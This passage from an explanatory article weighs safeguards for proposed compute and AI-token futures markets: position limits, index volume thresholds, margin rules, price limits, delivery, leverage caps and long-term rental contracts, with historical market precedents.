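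CME Group argues that the market would let companies see the present and future computing costs they have to plan around. Ornn, whose index Intercontinental Exchange plans to use, wants the CFTC to apply its existing law flexibly and keep the protections against manipulation (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). Andrawes Bahou, who runs the rival index company Compute Desk, told the CFTC that people will probably manipulate any index of on-demand and short-term rentals, because the samples are small and cheap to move. Bahou sells a different kind of index, but the warning is reasonable because each rental has more effect on an index when the sample is small.

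Carmen Li, the founder of Silicon Data, has much to gain from compute futures, but claims only that they help companies separate the risk of market prices from the risks of their own business. Li doesn't think futures can cure weak demand or badly allocated capital.

### Plans in Shanghai

The Shanghai government published guidelines in June 2026 that call for preparatory work on electricity and compute futures, Yicai reported. Ma's *China plans compute futures in Shanghai as AI computing demand surges* notes that they came weeks after CME announced its plan. The Standard's *China works on AI token futures market* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Shanghai Futures Exchange is in the early stages of designing futures on AI tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their services. One source said rivalry with the United States was part of the motive. The exchange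 has set no date. Its chairman, Tian Xiangyang, listed product plans in a speech on 15 October, and Yicai's brief report of the speech mentioned natural gas, paper and electricity, but not compute.

Zhang Jiaxu and Xia Ji of the Chinese think tank Hualue recommend a slower route in an opinion article for Yicai. Companies would begin with private forward contracts, swaps and insurance, and an exchange would list futures once the companies had some experience and a trusted index existed. This would give regulators time to see who wants to hedge. However, private contracts can hide large positions, as Archegos and Tsingshan showed, so regulators would need reports of these contracts from the start.

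### Position limits

A position limit caps the number of contracts that one trader may hold, usually with exemptions for hedgers. In the last days of a contract on physical goods, the CFTC's usual ceiling is a quarter of the supply that sellers could deliver. The agency has asked how to estimate that supply for compute. If the contract settles in cash, the number of chips in the index sample would be a sensible substitute for deliverable supply.

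Suppose the sample contains 10,000 chips and the limit is 2,500 contracts. In the earlier manipulation example, a trader spent $182,500 to raise an index based on a sample of this size by 2.5 cents. That rise brings in only $45,625 on 2,500 contracts, so the scheme loses money. A neocloud with 10,000 chips to hedge would need an exemption from the limit, and the exchange would have to watch its rental deals closely while the index company collected prices.

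Position limits fail if a trader can move to another exchange where they do not apply. A US Senate investigation found that in August 2006 NYMEX told the hedge fund Amaranth to reduce its very large position in natural gas. Amaranth moved much of it to Intercontinental Exchange, which was not subject to the limits, and lost about $6 billion the following month. If CME, Intercontinental Exchange and Architect all list compute futures, the CFTC would need to add up each trader's positions across the three, even though the contracts settle on different indexes.

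The timing of position limits also matters. In January 1980, the COMEX exchange in New York restricted silver positions after the Hunt brothers of Texas had bought a huge amount of the metal. Silver fell from about $50 an ounce to below $11 by late March. The limits probably ended a squeeze, but they also contributed to the crash.

There is little evidence that position limits restrain a boom with many buyers. A hundred optimistic funds can push up futures prices while each stays within its limit. American corn, wheat and soybeans all boomed in 2008 despite federal limits on speculators, although banks hedging commodity index investments had exemptions.

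### Minimum volumes for the index

A minimum-volume rule would stop an exchange from settling contracts on an index based on too few rentals. The CFTC has asked what the thresholds should be for the number of deals, their frequency and the share of any one contributor. The rule would also have to set a minimum number of independent companies. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warns that related companies could trade with each other to create an appearance of demand, and such deals would help a weak index pass a test based only on volume.

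The replacement of LIBOR supports the idea. The lending behind three-month dollar LIBOR usually came to less than $1 billion a day. The main replacement, SOFR, uses overnight loans worth about $1 trillion a day or more, so a single bank is unlikely to be able to move it. But SOFR still jumped from 2.43% to 5.25% on 17 September 2019 because cash was scarce. An index based on a large volume of trades protects traders against a false price, but the true price can still be very volatile.

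The exchange also needs a fallback for setting the index when volume is too low. Repeating the last accepted value is simple, but in a glut it would keep the index high while rents fell. Averaging deals over a longer period would delay the fall in the index but not hide it completely.

Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, described to Transformer the problem that the agency can't supervise technology companies. Thresholds partly get around this because the agency can stop an exchange from using those companies' data. Johnson's wider worry is that a few companies matter too much in both technology and finance. Johnson's example is the insurer AIG, whose reported $60 billion loss in the financial crisis threatened the world's largest banks. An index rule would not address the risk from a neocloud that is at once a large borrower, supplier and seller of futures.

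### Margins that don't jump in a crisis

Clearing houses can weaken a margin spiral by requiring more collateral in calm periods, so they need to raise requirements less in a crisis. In the earlier example, a speculator with $1.5 million had to sell $6.5 million of futures when the price fell 10% and the exchange doubled its margin to 20%. If margin had been 20% from the start, the speculator could have bought only $7.5 million of futures and would have had to sell $3.0 million after the same price drop.

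European law gives clearing houses three options for limiting sudden jumps in the deposits they require. They can add a 25% buffer and use it up when markets become volatile, give past crises at least 25% of the weight in their calculations, or set a floor based on ten years of price data. The third would be hard to apply to compute, since Nvidia began selling the H100 only in 2022. David Murphy, Michalis Vasios and Nicholas Vause of the Bank of England compared tools like these in 2016 and found that they could reduce the jumps, though how much depended on the settings. The tools also led to higher deposits in normal times.

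These tools did not prevent a large jump in margin when markets panicked in March 2020. Clearing houses around the world raised initial margin by roughly $300 billion, despite the European rules. The tools also don't reduce the daily payments from losing traders to winning ones, so the neocloud that had to pay $87.6 million after a 50-cent rise would still have to pay it.

### Daily price limits

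A daily price limit bars trades at prices more than a set distance from the previous day's. If news justifies a price rise from $2.50 to $3.25 and futures can rise only 10% a day, they take three days to get there. A neocloud that has sold futures then pays its margin in three parts and has two extra days to arrange a loan. But traders who want to close their positions may find nobody to trade with at the limit price.

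Kenneth Kim and Ghon Rhee compared Tokyo shares that hit their daily price limit between 1989 and 1992 with shares that almost did. The shares that hit the limit stayed more volatile over the next few days, which suggests that the limit had postponed some of the movement. When the London nickel market reopened in March 2022, the price fell to its new limit on each of the first four trading days.

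Limits can even speed up a fall. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day after a 7% drop, which gave investors a reason to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening. Regulators then dropped the rule.

Price limits work better against a sudden panic than against a change in fundamentals. In the crypto crash of October 2025, a pause of a few hours might have given buyers time to arrive. If customers have stopped renting chips, a pause only delays the fall in prices. A limit also has no effect on a forward curve that rises 1% a day for three months.

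### Physical delivery

If compute futures ended in delivery, a false index could not affect the final payment. Sellers who still held their contracts at expiry would have to supply chip time. If the futures price was above actual rents, a neocloud could sell contracts and deliver the hours, which would push the price down. This effect would be strongest near expiry, so delivery would do little to correct the price of a contract with two years left.

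The CFTC expects most of the first compute contracts to settle in cash because delivery is difficult to organise. Zhang and Xia point out that the seller would deliver a right to use machines for a period, and that customers who need fast responses can't accept machines in a distant region. They suggest registered certificates, modelled on those for green electricity, that give the holder access to a fixed amount of computing.

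Futures that require physical delivery can fall below zero when holders have nowhere to store the goods, as happened with oil. On 20 April 2020, holders of the expiring American crude contract had to prepare to collect oil in Cushing, Oklahoma, where other companies had already booked nearly all the storage. Those without tanks paid others to take the contracts, and the price closed at minus $37.63 a barrel. Brent crude futures, which can settle in cash, closed above $25 the same day. A speculator with unwanted GPU-hours would be in a similar position, since nobody can store them. But leaving chips idle costs less than disposing of oil, so the price should not fall far below zero.

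Requiring delivery could expose sellers to a squeeze. When on-demand chips sell out, as they did in early 2026, anyone who has sold futures without owning chips might have to rent them at any price. Position limits would therefore be more necessary for contracts that require delivery.

### Limits on retail leverage

Frank Partnoy is concerned that losses may fall on the people who understand them least, which is partly an argument for limiting how much small investors can borrow. The CFTC has asked what protections retail users of compute derivatives need.

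There is unusually good evidence that capping leverage protects retail traders. In 2010 the CFTC capped the leverage of American retail traders in the main currencies at 50 to 1. Rawley Heimer and Alp Simsek compared these traders with others whom the rule did not cover. The cap reduced trading volume by 23% and the losses of highly leveraged traders by 40%, and the gap between buying and selling prices did not widen. But the currency market is far too large for retail traders to move, so the study provides little evidence on whether leverage caps calm prices.

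Retail traders could matter more in a small compute market. If a cap cut their leverage from five times to two, prices would have to fall 50%, rather than 20%, to wipe out a trader's deposit. The cap would reduce both optimists' buying power during a boom and forced selling afterwards.

A cap on leverage doesn't make a product safe. In 2020 Bank of China sold its retail customers an unleveraged investment linked to American crude futures, and many lost everything they had put in when the oil price went negative.

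### A ban and the offshore argument

A ban would prevent all the problems that exchange-traded futures can cause, but it would also stop firms from using them to hedge and keep out sceptics whose selling might restrain a boom. Past bans on onion futures and on futures trading in Berlin and Vienna give little reason to expect that a ban would steady prices. Debt and private contracts could still produce a glut of data centres.

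Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and cryptocurrency companies, argues that without an American market, price discovery could move to scattered platforms or offshore. 金融界 lists the firm among the supporters of compute derivatives. The argument has some precedent. In 1990 and 1991 the Osaka exchange raised the deposit on Japanese stock-index futures in steps from 9% to 30%, and much of the trading moved to Singapore. Helix's H100 perpetual already trades outside the American system.

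However, the argument is stronger for speculation than for construction. An American bank is unlikely to base a $500 million loan on a perpetual future that trades on a small crypto exchange and has no forward curve. A refusal might therefore send speculation abroad and keep it from influencing lending. This would change if a large foreign exchange, most obviously Shanghai's, built an active market in contracts for later years.

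### One chip, a basket or a standard unit

Safeguards also depend on what the contract tracks. CME has chosen to track single chip models, which are the easiest to define. Wu Qichong, an analyst at Orient Securities' derivatives research institute, told Futures Daily that listing contracts for 36 consecutive months shows that CME designed them for institutions that manage risk. But a new generation of AI chips arrives every 18 to 24 months, so at least one, and perhaps two, will appear before the last listed contract expires.

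Traders can allow for the H100's rent to decline as the chip ages, but owners will also gradually retire their H100s or move them to uses that the index doesn't cover. The sample of rentals will shrink, making the index easier to distort just as the most distant contracts come due. An exchange could require a minimum number of rentals for each chip model and stop listing distant months once the sample nears that minimum.

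Single-chip contracts also leave out the chips that builders care about most. A company planning a data centre for 2028 may fill it with a chip that nobody can rent today. It could hedge only roughly with B200 futures. For example, if it expects the new chip to rent for $6.00 an hour, twice the B200's $3.00, it could sell two B200 contracts for each new chip.

| What happens by 2028 | B200 rent | New chip's rent | Result on two B200 contracts, per hour | Builder's total, per hour |
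|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents are as expected | $3.00 | $6.00 | 0 | $6.00 |
| Demand for AI falls by a quarter | $2.25 | $4.50 | +$1.50 | $6.00 |
| The new chip disappoints | $3.20 | $4.80 | −$0.40 | $4.40 |

The hedge fully protects the builder against weak demand for AI. But if the new chip disappoints, the older one keeps its value, and the builder loses on both the rent and the futures. A lender who knew only that the builder had hedged would miss this risk.

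A contract based on a basket of chips could last through several chip generations and would draw on more rentals. The exchange would have to replace chips carefully, because a swap can change the basket's average price even when no rent has changed. If a basket holds an H100 that rents for $2 and a B200 that rents for $4, the average is $3. Replacing the H100 with a new chip that rents for $7 raises the average to $5.50. Index companies can rescale the new basket so that it also starts at $3, but someone who sold a three-year contract to hedge H100s would end up hedging different chips.

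With a standard compute unit, the exchange converts every chip into a common measure. A neocloud whose new chip does the work of six standard units would sell futures on six units for each chip, and the contract would never go out of date. The conversion rate is hard to set because a chip's performance in real use can differ widely from its data sheet. Zhang and Xia say that four index companies' quotes for a standardised unit have differed by more than $2 an hour and have sometimes moved in opposite directions. Until those gaps narrow, a contract on one widely used chip, listed for perhaps 18 months, looks safer than one on a universal unit listed for three years.

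### Futures on AI tokens

The CFTC's request mentions tokens as another possible basis for compute futures, and EconoTimes reports that the Hyperliquid Policy Center wants the agency to allow contracts on both tokens and chip rents. Yicai Xing, an independent researcher, sets out a full design in *AI Token Futures Market*, dated March 2026. The contract would track a Standard Inference Token, defined as a token from any model that reaches roughly GPT-4 Turbo's test scores from January 2024. One contract would cover a million tokens and settle in cash on a volume-weighted average of companies' prices, with each company's weight capped at 30%.

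Fixing the quality at an early 2024 level keeps the contract from being tied to old chips but may leave it tied to old models. By Xing's figures, the price of GPT-4-level output fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $1.50 two years later. By 2029 hardly anyone may pay for such a model. Xing would adjust the prices of better models by their test scores, but scores stop rising near 100%. A model that scores 95 against a standard of 86 would get a downward price adjustment of only 9.5%, even if it costs thirty times as much. The index would then jump whenever customers moved to a more expensive model.

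Token futures would suit a company that buys AI services better than one that rents out chips. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed for each token and customers respond by using twice as many, the token price could halve while chip rents stay the same. A neocloud that had bought or sold token futures as a hedge would then gain or lose money on them with no offsetting change in its rental income.

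The contract size and market-maker requirements also need work. The simulations start from a price of about $2 per million tokens, so one contract would be worth about $2, compared with $1,825 for CME's contract at $2.50 an hour. A company spending $1 million a month on tokens would need about 500,000 contracts to hedge a month's spending. Market-makers would need $50 million of capital but would have to quote prices for only 50 contracts, worth about $100 in total.

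The safeguards don't work well together either. Initial margin would be 8% to 12%, but trading would pause only after a 15% move, for ten minutes, and after a 25% move, until the next session. A sudden fall could therefore wipe out a buyer's whole deposit before the first pause. Margin would also depend on the last 20 days' volatility. For a one-day position, Xing's formula gives a margin of 7.6% when annual volatility is 40% and 18.9% when it is 100%, the kind of increase that feeds a margin spiral.

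Xing tested the contract on 10,000 simulated price paths covering three years. Prices tend to return to a trend that falls about 30% a year, and they jump suddenly three times a year on average, mostly upwards. About 15% of the paths include a rise of more than 100%. In the baseline case, hedging reduces the standard deviation of a year's token costs by 64%, from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens.

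Xing estimates that hedging would reduce volatility by 62% to 78% across three scenarios. But the paper's variance reductions of 87%, 91% and 78% imply that standard deviation would fall by 64%, 70% and 53%. Even a 53% reduction would make hedging valuable. The simulations can't show whether futures would amplify a boom, because their spot price doesn't respond to futures trading. They also leave out lenders, new data centres and forced sales.

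### Long-term contracts and resale

Companies can also share price risk without an open market for speculators. A neocloud and an AI developer could sign a three-year deal in which the rent follows the market but never goes below $2.00 or above $3.00. The neocloud would still collect $2.00 if the market rent fell to $1.50, and the developer would pay $3.00 if it rose to $4.00. Neither side posts daily margin, so a temporary price rise can't bankrupt a well-hedged neocloud.

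Lenders can also base loans on the lower limit. On the terms of the earlier loan example, a guaranteed $2.00 an hour supports a loan of about $25,640 per chip. The guarantee is also better evidence of demand than a speculator's purchase, because it comes from a customer who expects to use the chips.

Customers can also be wrong, and many polysilicon buyers broke their long contracts when the price fell. A deposit of several months' rent would give a neocloud some protection but would tie up the developer's money. Long deals also don't help small companies and universities, which the White House found were unable to commit to enough capacity to get a good price.

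Resale could help those smaller users. Suppose a developer has reserved 1,000 chips at $2.40 an hour but will need only 700 for the next three months. If it sublets the other 300 at $1.80, it recovers three quarters of what it pays for them, and someone else gets 657,000 GPU-hours that would have gone unused. Unlike a cash-settled future, resale puts more computing time on the market during a shortage. In a glut, it would push visible rents down before lenders financed more chips.

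Amazon has let customers resell some reserved cloud capacity since 2012. In a larger precedent, federal regulators required American gas pipelines in 1992 to let customers resell capacity they had booked, and resale became a routine part of the gas business. The CFTC has no comparable power over cloud companies, and many of them would rather sell new capacity than compete with their own customers. But if neoclouds allowed resale and reported the prices, index companies would also have a larger sample of deals for calculating the prices used to settle futures.
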